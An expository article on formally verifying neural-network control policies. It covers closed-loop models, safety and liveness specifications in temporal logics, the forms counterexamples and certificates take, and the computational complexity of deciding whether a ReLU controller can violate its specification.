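# Verifying learned policies against formal specifications: counterexamples, certificates and computational cost

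## What does it mean for a learned policy to meet a specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a system behaves as its designers require. Computer scientists developed it for software and digital hardware, and roboticists later applied it to conventional controllers. A newer branch deals with learned policies. A policy, or controller, is a function that maps observations, or the whole history of observations, to an action. A learned policy is one produced by training, usually a neural network. People can seldom tell from a network's weights what it will do. But the network is still an exact sequence of arithmetic operations, so, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, it can in principle be verified in the same way as a program.

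Verification aims to establish whether a policy behaves acceptably in every situation in a given set, whereas testing checks only the situations in which the policy is run. Verification therefore requires a mathematical description of what the policy acts on and another of what counts as acceptable behaviour.

### Policy and plant

Control engineers call the system that a policy acts on the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a robot arm or a heating circuit. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as a rule for its next state,

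x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t),

where x_t is the state at step t and u_t is the action. If the policy π computes the action from the state, so that u_t = π(x_t), the two functions merge into one:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) = g(x_t).

The map g describes the closed loop of policy and plant, in which each action affects what the policy receives next. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the loop, and the horizon is the number of steps checked. A policy with memory also fits this description if the state includes the memory's contents. The closed loop is often called a "neural feedback system", and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists "neural feedback loop" and "neural network control system" as alternatives.

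A closed loop small enough to work out by hand has a single number x as its state. Writing x' for the next state, let

x' = 1.2x + u(x),

with the policy

- u(x) = −(x − 1) for x above 1,
- u(x) = −(x + 1) for x below −1,
- u(x) = 0 in between.

Without control, the state x moves 20% further from zero at every step. The policy does nothing while x is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, it pushes x back toward zero by the distance between x and the nearest end of the range.

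This policy is a neural network, though a tiny one. A layer of a network, in Bollig's definition, multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in verification research is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). With it, the three cases above become one formula:

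u(x) = ReLU(−x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1).

For x above 1, the first term is zero and the second is −(x − 1). For x below −1, the second term is zero and the first is −x − 1 = −(x + 1). Between −1 and 1, both terms are zero. The network has two hidden neurons, with input weights −1 and 1, biases of −1, and output weights 1 and −1. The plant's part can also be written with ReLUs, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so one step of the whole closed loop is a ReLU network with four hidden neurons.

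Other networks of this size are harder to interpret. Bollig shows two networks with three hidden neurons each. One has weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig says it is much less clear what it computes. Training produces networks like the second, often with thousands or millions of weights.

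Starting from x = 0.5, the example runs through the states 0.5, 0.6, 0.72, 0.864, 1.0368 and 1.20736. The policy outputs zero in the first four states and −0.0368 in the fifth.

Real plants are less predictable than this. Wind pushes an aircraft, and a model of a motor is slightly wrong. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, therefore add a disturbance ε to each step. In their definition the next state is

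x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

where F describes the plant's own motion, the matrix B describes how the action enters it, δ is the duration of a step, and ε may be any element of a given set E. One state now has many possible successors, and one start gives rise to a whole bundle of trajectories. The reachable set at step t collects all the states in which the closed loop can be after t steps.

The set E matters because every verdict applies to the plant as modelled. Suppose the true growth factor in the example were 1.3 instead of 1.2. Starting from x = 1, the state would then reach 1.3 in a single step, so a proof that x never exceeds 1.25 would hold for the model but not for the real plant. A larger E protects against some such errors, but it makes the problem harder because the policy must also cope with disturbances that may never occur.

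### One decision or a whole run

The simplest properties of a network concern a single decision, for example that a small change to a given picture must not change its label, or that a credit decision must not depend on a sensitive attribute. These properties can be stated precisely. We cannot verify that an image classifier is right, because, as Bollig observes, nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Akinwande and colleagues call the verification of single-decision properties "open-loop", meaning that it examines the network in isolation.

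For a controller, such properties are easy to state but may establish little about how the system behaves over time. In the example, the policy's output never exceeds 0.25 in magnitude as long as x lies between 0 and 1.25. This property concerns only u, so it holds whatever plant the policy controls. If the growth factor is 2 instead of 1.2, the same policy still satisfies it, but for x above 1 the next state is 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, so the state grows by 1 at every step without limit.

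In verification research, a specification for a controller is a precise statement of which trajectories are allowed. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave this idea its standard form for computer programs in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

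### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider classify requirements by how they can fail. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More precisely, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run satisfying P. For example, once x exceeds 1.25, no continuation of the run can satisfy the requirement "x never exceeds 1.25", so the finite run up to that moment is enough to prove the violation.

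A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in P, so no finite run can refute the property by itself. Take the requirement "eventually x is above 1" in the example, starting from x = 0. A run of a thousand zeros, viewed only as a sequence, could still be followed by a 2. We can refute the requirement by reasoning about the rule, which gives 1.2 · 0 + 0 = 0, so the state never leaves zero.

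Safety and liveness properties also require different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that makes progress at each step and cannot do so forever. Many natural requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "the robot stays in the corridor until it reaches the door" combines the safety requirement that the robot not leave the corridor early with the liveness requirement that it eventually reach the door. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

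Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The robot reaches the door" is a liveness property, but "the robot reaches the door within 100 steps" is a safety property, because a run that has not reached the door by step 100 has failed, whatever it does later. Much of the research on neural controllers uses a fixed horizon, so it deals with safety properties even when the requirement is to reach a goal.

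### Two languages for specifications

English sentences about time are ambiguous, so researchers write specifications in temporal logics. The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, simple facts that are true or false of a state, such as "the robot is in office 1". Formulas combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with operators for time: "next", "eventually" (◇), "always" (□) and "until". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use a robot in an office building as their example. Its requirements amount to

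□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B.

The formula requires the robot to visit office 1 and office 2 "always eventually". At every moment, another visit to each office must still lie ahead, so the robot has to return to both infinitely often. The robot must also "always" stay out of the conference room while people are using it, and "eventually" visit the break room, which means at least once. Only the conference room requirement is a safety property.

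LTL has no numbers in it, neither for the state nor for the clock. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its atomic statements compare a real-valued quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, illustrate the language, which they invented, with a signal x that must settle after a trigger:

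□( |x| < 6 ∧ ( ↑trigger ⇒ ◇[0,600] □[0,300] |x| < 1 ) ).

The formula requires the magnitude of x to stay below 6 at all times. It also requires that, within 600 time units of the trigger switching on, x enters a stretch of at least 300 time units in which its magnitude stays below 1. Although the formula contains an "eventually", its intervals are finite, so any violation is evident at most 900 time units after the trigger. The whole formula is therefore a safety property.

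An STL formula also has a numerical value for each run, called its robustness, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the requirement. For "always |x| at most 1.25" and the six states listed earlier, the largest |x| is 1.20736, so the robustness is 1.25 − 1.20736 = 0.04264. A negative robustness would mean a violation. A search for violations can therefore work by gradually reducing the robustness, which it could not do with only a true or false result.

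Maler and Ničković built their tool for monitoring, which checks one recorded run at a time. Even this requires a convention, because a recording may end before an event that the formula requires. Maler and Ničković count the formula as false in that case. The opposite convention would give a different verdict on the same data.

Manganaris and colleagues surveyed verification methods for robot policies and found that methods supporting more complex temporal formulas usually scale worse and make stronger assumptions about the environment. Methods that can handle anything expressible in LTL tend to need a finite model of the world, which the survey describes as unrealistic in most cases. Methods that work directly on continuous states mostly handle simpler requirements, such as avoiding a region or settling near a target.

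The one-number example has two specifications of the simplest kind, both for starts between 0 and 1:

- always |x| at most 1.25;
- always |x| at most 1.22.

The first is true and the second is false. The run from 0.5 satisfies both over five steps, so that test could not distinguish between them.

### The question and its negation

With these pieces in place, the verification question takes a fixed form. Let I be the set of initial states and φ the specification. The policy is compliant if

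for all initial states in I and for all sequences of disturbances, the resulting trajectory satisfies φ.

The negation swaps the quantifiers:

there exists an initial state in I and there exists a sequence of disturbances such that the resulting trajectory violates φ.

Akinwande and colleagues set two requirements, and a policy must meet both. The avoid requirement is that no possible state lies in the unsafe set for its step, at any step up to the horizon T. The reach requirement is that, for each starting state, there is a step no later than T at which every possible state lies in the goal set. This step must be the same for all disturbances, which is stricter than letting each disturbed run reach the goal set at a different step.

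Theorists often prefer to ask whether a policy can violate its specification. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) defines bounded reachability as the question of whether some input x in an initial set reaches a target set when the network is applied t times, for some t ≤ T. If the target set is the set of unsafe states, "yes" means that the policy can violate its specification.

The two forms need different kinds of evidence. One bad trajectory proves the "there exists" statement, and anybody can check it by running the closed loop. An object that shows a violation in this way is called a witness, or counterexample. Checking good trajectories one at a time cannot prove the "for all" statement, because even the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many starting states. Proving compliance requires an argument that covers all of them together. A certificate is an object that lets one check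 such an argument. One example is an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave.

Falsification searches for a behavior that violates the specification, without trying to prove compliance. Finding one proves that the policy does not meet the specification, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that a search that finds none does not guarantee correctness.

A verifier tries both to prove that a policy meets its specification and to find a violation. It is sound if it never returns "compliant" for a policy that violates the specification, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite verdict. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "compliant" is complete. The tool that Li and colleagues describe can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

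An "unknown" verdict usually comes from approximation. Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set with a simpler shape that is certain to contain the reachable set. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, and the verdict "compliant" is sound. For one step of the example from states between 1 and 2, bounding the two parts separately puts 1.2x between 1.2 and 2.4 and u(x) between −1 and 0, so the bound on the next state runs from 0.2 to 2.4. The exact formula is x' = 0.2x + 1, so the true next state lies between 1.2 and 1.4. The separate bounds give a wider range because they don't account for u(x) being most negative when x is largest. A reported violation at the value 2 would be a spurious counterexample, a violation that lies in the over-approximation but that no real run produces.

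Splitting the range into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately tightens the estimate. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the leading verifiers for networks in isolation regain completeness by splitting repeatedly in this way. However, the number of pieces can explode, and computational complexity theory describes when to expect some such explosion from every method.

### A short primer on computational cost

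Complexity theory studies yes-or-no questions with infinitely many instances. Here an instance might consist of a network's weights, a plant, a set of starting states and a specification, and its size n is the number of symbols needed to write it down. The theory describes how the computation that the best algorithm needs grows with n in the worst case. Some instances may be far easier than the worst ones.

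| Class | Which questions belong to it |
|---|---|
| P | Some algorithm answers them in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n². Theorists treat this as the mark of a feasible problem. |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take far longer. |
| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. |
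| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer them, though the running time may be exponential. |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long. |
| EXPSPACE | An exponential amount of memory is enough to answer them. |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance correctly, whatever time and memory it has. Such questions lie outside all the classes above. |

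Undecidability, the oldest of these ideas, dates from the 1930s, when Gödel, Turing and Church showed that some mathematical problems have no general method of solution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computability and Complexity*).

If "does a violating start exist?" belongs to NP, with the violating start as the short proof, then "is the policy compliant?" belongs to coNP by definition. Compliance may or may not have short proofs too. Some problems have short proofs for both answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of whether a number has a divisor (other than 1) up to some limit, where such a divisor proves "yes" and the complete list of prime factors proves "no". Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP and coNP differ. If they do, "no" answers to the hardest problems in NP don't all have short proofs.

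A problem is hard for a class if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in the class. If it also belongs to the class, it is complete for that class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers. P lies inside both NP and coNP, both of these lie inside PSPACE, PSPACE lies inside NEXP, and NEXP lies inside EXPSPACE. Whether P equals NP is an open question, but NEXP is known to contain problems that are not in NP, so a NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

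These classifications also depend on how numbers are written. The number 1,000 takes a thousand strokes in unary but only ten digits in binary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 60-digit binary numeral can denote more seconds than the estimated age of the universe. For a controller, the relevant number is the horizon T. Simulating T steps takes time proportional to T, which is linear in the length of T written in unary but exponential in its length in binary. *Iterated Narrow Networks* therefore places bounded reachability for ReLU networks in NP when T is in unary, but only in NEXP when it is in binary.

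## What does a counterexample look like when behaviour unfolds over time?

For a property of a single decision, a counterexample is one input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a robot whose policy chooses between going forward, left and right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the policy must never choose forward, even if noise changes the sensor reading within a given range. If the policy chooses forward for any reading in that range, that reading is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by evaluating the network once.

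An input that violates a specification may never occur in operation. Suppose the specification for the one-number policy requires outputs of at most 0.25 in magnitude for every x from 0 to 1.5. The policy violates it at x = 1.5, since u(1.5) = −0.5. But closed-loop runs that start between 0 and 1 never exceed 1.25, so the policy never receives that input in those runs. A counterexample about operation has to include how the closed loop reached the violation, and its form depends on the specification.

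| Specification | Example | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | Never choose "forward" with an obstacle ahead | One input |
| Safety | Never enter the conference room while people are using it | A finite run that ends in the violation |
| Liveness | Eventually visit the break room | An infinite run, often written as a prefix and a loop |
| Branching time | Either all runs avoid the conference room or all runs avoid the storage room | A tree of runs |
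| Probability bound | Collide with probability at most 1% | A set of runs whose total probability exceeds the bound |
| Comparison of runs | Equal inputs give equal outputs | Two or more runs |

### Safety: a finite run

Computer scientists call a finite run that refutes a safety property a bad prefix.

The second specification for the running example, "always |x| at most 1.22" for starts between 0 and 1, has a two-step counterexample. The run from x = 1 is 1, 1.2, 1.24, which violates the specification at step 2. No counterexample is shorter, because the state after one step from any allowed start is at most 1.2. The run from 0.5 satisfies the specification for five steps and violates it at the sixth, where the state is about 1.241.

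The starts are now limited to the interval from 0 to 0.1. Each step multiplies the state x by 1.2 until x passes 1. Starting from 0.1, the state is 0.1 · 1.2¹² ≈ 0.892 after 12 steps and about 1.070 after 13. The rule above 1 is x' = 0.2x + 1, which gives 1.214 at step 14 and 1.243 at step 15. The start 0.1 therefore leads to a violation at step 15.

No run from another permitted start leaves the bound sooner than the run from 0.1. The closed-loop map has slope 1.2 between −1 and 1 and slope 0.2 above 1, so a larger state always has a larger successor, and two runs always keep their order. Every run that starts below 0.1 therefore stays below the run from 0.1, which stays within the bound through step 14. The shortest witness therefore has 15 steps.

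The shortest witness has 27 steps if the largest permitted start is 0.01, and 40 steps if it is 0.001. Each extra decimal place in the problem's description adds 12 or 13 steps. Theorists have studied how long the shortest witness can get in the worst case for policies that read sequences.

### Liveness: a lasso

No finite run can refute a liveness property, so a counterexample has to be a finite description of an infinite run. Hamilton (2016), in *Generating Counterexamples for Model Checking by Transformation*, analyses systems in which two processes share a resource. Each process is thinking, waiting for the resource or using it. The safety requirement is that the two processes never use the resource at the same time, and the liveness requirement is that a waiting process eventually gets the resource.

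In Hamilton's first system, a waiting process may take the resource whatever the other is doing. Both processes request it, one takes it, then the other takes it too. That is a bad prefix of four steps. In the second system, a waiting process may take the resource only while the other is thinking. If both request it before either takes it, both wait, and nothing that happens afterwards changes this. The witness is the run

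(thinking, thinking), (waiting, thinking), then (waiting, waiting) forever.

Researchers call this shape a lasso. It has a stem, the part that occurs once, and a loop, the part that repeats.

*A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) recounts Vardi and Wolper's proof that if a system with finitely many states violates an LTL formula, some violating run consists of a stem followed by a loop that repeats forever. The argument uses a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if the machine passes through a designated state infinitely often. One builds such an automaton for the negation of the formula and runs it alongside the system. Because the pair has finitely many combined states, a violating run must visit some designated combined state twice. The part of the run before the first visit becomes the stem, and the part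 between the two visits becomes the loop. Repeating the loop forever gives a run that still violates the formula. Bollig notes that testing whether a Büchi automaton accepts anything takes time linear in its number of states and transitions, so once the combined system is built, the search time grows only linearly with its size, though that size may be enormous.

This argument fails when states are continuous. In the running example, every run that starts between 0.5 and 1 violates the requirement "x eventually exceeds 1.25", because x climbs towards 1.25 without reaching it. But none of these runs repeats a state, so none of them contains a lasso.

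*SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), an exchange format for software-verification tasks, avoids this problem with a looser kind of loop. The stem of the lasso is still a concrete run, but the loop only has to return to a condition, not to the same state. From any state that meets the condition at the head of the loop, the program must always come back to that point with the condition true again. In the example, "x lies between 0 and 1.25" works because the next state always lies in that range too. The condition is an invariant, which is also what is used to prove safety. So a refutation of a liveness property on continuous states can contain a small proof about infinitely many states.

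Learned controllers can also fail this way. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (2020) discusses Custard, a neural network that sets the rate at which a computer sends data. Earlier researchers had examined whether Custard could settle on a rate that leaves bandwidth unused and never try a higher one.

### When one run is not enough

LTL describes one run at a time, while computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching of possible futures, with operators for "on every continuation" and "on some continuation". The distinction matters when disturbances or random choices can lead from the same state to different futures. In a deterministic closed loop, each state has only one continuation, so the two operators are equivalent.

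The branching-time requirement in the table is that either all runs avoid the conference room or all runs avoid the storage room. It fails if one run enters the conference room and another enters the storage room, so a counterexample needs both runs, joined at their common start. *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 2002) showed that such trees are the general form of counterexample for the part of CTL that uses only "every continuation", and for a larger class of logics. Many tools still returned a single path, and *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Busard, 2012) points out that a single path only partly explains some branching-time violations.

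Requirements that some continuation succeeds are harder to refute. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) uses a small board game with a two-sided die and the false property "the player can win without ever throwing a 1". A counterexample has to cover every way of playing on without a 1. It also has to record that the states along the way have no outgoing moves beyond those shown, because a single missing move might lead to a win. Rensink calls these states closed. Such a counterexample resembles a certificate, since refuting "some run succeeds" means showing that every run fails.

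#### Probabilities

Refuting the claim that collisions have a probability of at most 1% takes a set of colliding runs whose combined probability exceeds 1%, rather than a single collision. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, show how to generate such counterexamples for Markov chains, which are models that move from each state to the next with fixed probabilities.

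In an example from Han and colleagues, the probability of reaching a certain kind of state must be at most 0.5. Five of the paths that reach one have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. At least three paths are needed to exceed the bound. The first three have a total probability of 0.55 (the paper prints 0.56, an addition error), and the first two with the fourth have 0.52. Han and colleagues call a counterexample minimal if it has as few paths as possible, and smallest if, in addition, no other minimal counterexample has a higher total probability. Both of these sets are minimal, but only the first is smallest.

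Finding the most probable path is a shortest-path problem. If each move of probability p gets the length −log p, then multiplying probabilities becomes adding lengths, and the most probable path is the shortest one. A smallest counterexample consists of the k shortest paths, where k is the smallest number for which their total probability exceeds the bound. This k can be huge. For a protocol in which computers in a ring elect a leader, Han and colleagues found that the number of paths can grow double exponentially in parameters such as the number of processes. If the requirement is "less than 0.5" instead of "at most 0.5", there may be no finite counterexample, because infinitely many paths may be needed for the sum to reach exactly 0.5.

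Nobody can read a witness with millions of paths, so researchers have looked for summaries. Han and colleagues compress the paths into a regular expression, a formula that describes their pattern. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, group paths that are likely to give the same debugging information. Another option is to show only a part of the model where the probability is already too high. However, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that deciding whether a small enough part exists is NP-complete, even for Markov chains without cycles.

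With continuous states, even a list of runs may not be enough to form a counterexample. If the running example's start is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every individual run has probability zero, but an interval of starts can serve as a counterexample. For example, a requirement might allow the state to exceed 1.22 within two steps with probability at most 5%. Two steps from a start x near 1 lead to 0.24x + 1, which exceeds 1.22 whenever x is above 11/12. The interval from 11/12 to 1 has probability 1/12, or about 8.3%, so it refutes the requirement.

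#### Comparisons

Some requirements relate runs to each other. In *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers*, Winter and Zimmermann (2024) give the example of a print system that must give equal outputs for equal inputs. Two runs together violate this requirement, though neither is wrong by itself, if the user presses the same buttons in both and the document appears in only one. In the running example, the requirement "two runs that start at most 0.1 apart stay at most 0.1 apart" fails for runs that start at 0 and 0.1, because after one step their states are 0 and 0.12.

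*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) uses a standard trick to reduce a property of two runs to an ordinary property of one run. It combines two copies of the network into one function that takes both inputs, which doubles the size of the system.

When a requirement mixes "some run" with "all runs", a counterexample may have to be a function from runs to runs. For example, refuting "there is a run to which every other run stands in a given relation" requires giving, for each candidate run, another run that breaks the relation. Winter and Zimmermann show that in some cases no program can compute such a function, and they give an algorithm that determines whether a computable one exists and, if so, constructs it.

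### What a replay needs

In a deterministic closed loop, the initial state determines the whole trajectory. The counterexample for initial states up to 0.1 is therefore the single number 0.1, from which anyone with the policy and the plant can recompute the 15 steps.

When disturbances affect the system, a counterexample must also record the disturbance at each step. Suppose the next state in the running example is 1.2x + u(x) + ε, with ε at most 0.01 in magnitude, and the bound is 1.25, which holds without disturbances. Starting from x = 1 with ε = 0.01 at both steps, the run is 1, 1.21, 1.252, which violates the bound. The initial state alone would not reproduce this violation. If the policy samples its actions at random, the record must also include the sampled actions or enough information to regenerate them.

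If a policy has memory, a counterexample that starts mid-run must include the memory's contents, and a real history must be able to produce them. A counterexample that starts with the memory in its usual initial state doesn't need to record them, because replaying the observations reconstructs everything else. Marzari and colleagues include the requirement of a real history in their definition of a violation for recurrent networks, whose memory is a vector of numbers called the hidden state. They warn that the usual over-approximations include hidden states that no history produces, which leads to spurious counterexamples.

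### Which witness is most useful

Most violations have many witnesses, and engineers often choose the shortest to help them find the fault. The policy does nothing in 13 steps of the 15-step witness. The two-step witness from x = 1 leaves out most of those steps, which makes the fault easier to see. Above 1, the policy pushes back too weakly, and the state settles near 1.25.

A longer counterexample can be closer to normal operation than the shortest one. In the example, disturbances of 0.01 break the bound of 1.25 in two steps, while disturbances of only 0.001 take four, passing through 1.201, 1.2412 and 1.24924 to reach 1.250848. The longer run is more worrying because such small disturbances are more likely to occur. Other researchers look for the largest violation. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), for example, maximises the amount by which a state violates a stability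 condition on a neural controller.

A witness can also leave out too much. A list of states where p holds, followed by a state where q holds, is enough to show that p holds until q does. Rensink observes that this list doesn't show whether q was true earlier, in which case a shorter witness existed. Rensink therefore recommends recording whether p holds and whether q holds at every intermediate state, even though logic doesn't require it.

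A single point also gives little information about how widespread a fault is. In the running example, all starts above 11/12 violate the bound 1.22 at step 2, and reporting that interval is more informative than reporting only the start 1. For networks in isolation, researchers can compute the whole set of violating inputs, but this can be slow. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds on VCAS, a benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance. An approximate method called PREMAP covered 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds.

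In a closed loop, the region where a violation occurs may be the wrong one to examine. Once a pole has fallen over, for example, no action can save it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces violating regions back through the recorded actions to earlier states, which are then used for further training. It goes back 10 steps for a policy that balances a pole on a cart, and all 200 for one that must drive a car out of a valley within 200 steps, because that failure shows only at the end and may have begun at any step. The regions come from over-approximations, so some may contain no real violation. A single run that violates the specification when replayed is a real counterexample, which is a reason to keep at least one such run alongside any region.

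## How hard is it to decide whether a controller can break its specification?

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the closed loop, but deciding whether one exists can take far longer, and the difficulty depends heavily on how many steps the specification covers. The simplest case is a single application of a ReLU network. An instance consists of the network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of bad outputs, with linear inequalities describing both sets, and the problem is to decide whether any permitted input leads to a bad output.

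### One application of a network

At any given input, each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its value on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula. Looking for a bad input then means maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

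In the running example, two steps of the closed loop form one deeper network, and the specification requires the state to stay at or below 1.22 for all initial states x between 0 and 1. The policy outputs zero at the first step, so the state becomes 1.2x. At the second step, only the neuron that computes ReLU(1.2x − 1) can be either active or inactive.

- If it is inactive, x is at most 5/6 and the state after two steps is 1.44x, which is at most 1.2. This case contains no violation.
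- If it is active, x is at least 5/6 and the state after two steps is 0.24x + 1. This reaches 1.24 at x = 1, which is a violation.

Two linear programmes settle the question here. With k undecided neurons, there may be 2^k cases.

The list of active neurons also serves as a short proof of a violation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that the problem is NP-complete and proposed the bad input as the short proof. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noted that inputs are real numbers and that the argument didn't show that any bad input could be written down in a reasonable number of digits. They used the list of active neurons instead, which needs only one bit per neuron. A checker sets up the corresponding linear programme and solves it. By a standard theorem, if a linear programme with rational coefficients has an optimal solution,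 it has one of polynomial length, so a short bad input does exist.

The same argument shows that some versions of the problem are easy. Checking a network without ReLUs takes only one linear programme. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so does the number of cases, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The general problem is NP-hard because a network can encode 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete puzzle. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false and 1 − x for "not x". Then the expression

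1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three alternatives is true, and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these expressions for k clauses outputs k exactly when the variables satisfy all of them.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1. For example, no truth value of X satisfies both of the clauses "X or X or X" and "not X or not X or not X", but the input x = 0.5 makes both expressions equal to 1. Linear inequalities can't exclude this input while allowing 0 and 1, because any set they describe contains all the points between any two of its members.

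Katz and colleagues added an extra output to detect such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it fails to exclude any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version. Sälzer and Lange's own repair is the function

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring this output to be zero for every variable completes the encoding.

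Verification is NP-hard even for some simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: a negative number, zero and a positive number.

### Many steps

A controller acts repeatedly, so a run applies the closed-loop map again and again. In November 2026, Olivier Bournez, Johanne Cohen and Adrian Wurm showed in *Iterated Narrow Networks* how the difficulty depends on the number of steps. Their networks map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four numbers in the same range and have at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The initial set and the target set are convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The question is whether some start reaches the target within T applications of the network. This problem is

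- NP-complete if T is in unary,
- NEXP-complete if T is in binary,
- undecidable if there is no bound on the number of steps.

When a run lasts at most T steps, a list of active neurons can again prove a violation, but it needs an entry for each neuron at every step. For a controller with 100 ReLU neurons that acts 50 times a second for an hour, the list has 18 million entries. Because the list grows in proportion to T, the problem is in NP if T is written in unary and in NEXP if T is written in binary.

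Bournez, Cohen and Wurm show that the problem is also as hard as these classes by turning any Turing machine into a four-number network. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with finitely many internal states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

### A Turing machine in four numbers

The network has to store a whole tape of zeros and ones in a single number. Ordinary binary notation doesn't work because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would have the same code. A ReLU network also couldn't read the first binary digit, because that digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

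The solution, which goes back to work by Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991, is to write the tape in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. Every code with first digit 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every code with first digit 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. A continuous function can therefore change from 1 to 3 in the gap between them:

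lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾).

For any valid code x, this is the first digit. Subtracting it from 4x removes that digit and moves the others forward. For x = 31/64, the first digit is 1 and 4x − 1 is 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4. Computing (x + d)/4 adds a digit d at the front.

The first of the network's four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head, starting with the nearest cell. The second starts with a few digits for the machine's internal state, followed by the tape from the head onwards. The third holds intermediate results. To move the head one cell to the right, the network removes the first tape digit from the second number and puts it at the front of the first number. Each application of the network performs part of a machine step, and the number of applications per step does not depend on the tape's length.

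The fourth number deals with invalid starts. A verification question covers every start in a convex set, and almost none of them encodes a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which contains neither a 1 nor a 3. The network still computes something from such a start, and the result might land in the target set by accident. The answer would then be "yes" even if the machine accepts no tape.

No ReLU network can turn all these starts into valid codes beforehand. The valid codes are isolated from one another by gaps, so a continuous function that maps a convex set into them has to map every point to the same code. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm therefore flag the invalid starts instead. Before simulating anything, each application of the network computes an error ε. The error is zero if the leading tape digits are valid and the state digits represent one of the machine's states, and positive otherwise.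 The network then replaces the fourth number x₄ by

max(x₄, ε) = x₄ + ReLU(ε − x₄).

This number starts at zero, can never decrease, and must be zero in the target set. If the first number is 1/8, the error is 1/2, so a run from that start can never reach the target. A single application checks only the leading digits, but the simulation brings further digits to the front, so the checks eventually cover every cell the head visits. The remaining cells don't affect the run.

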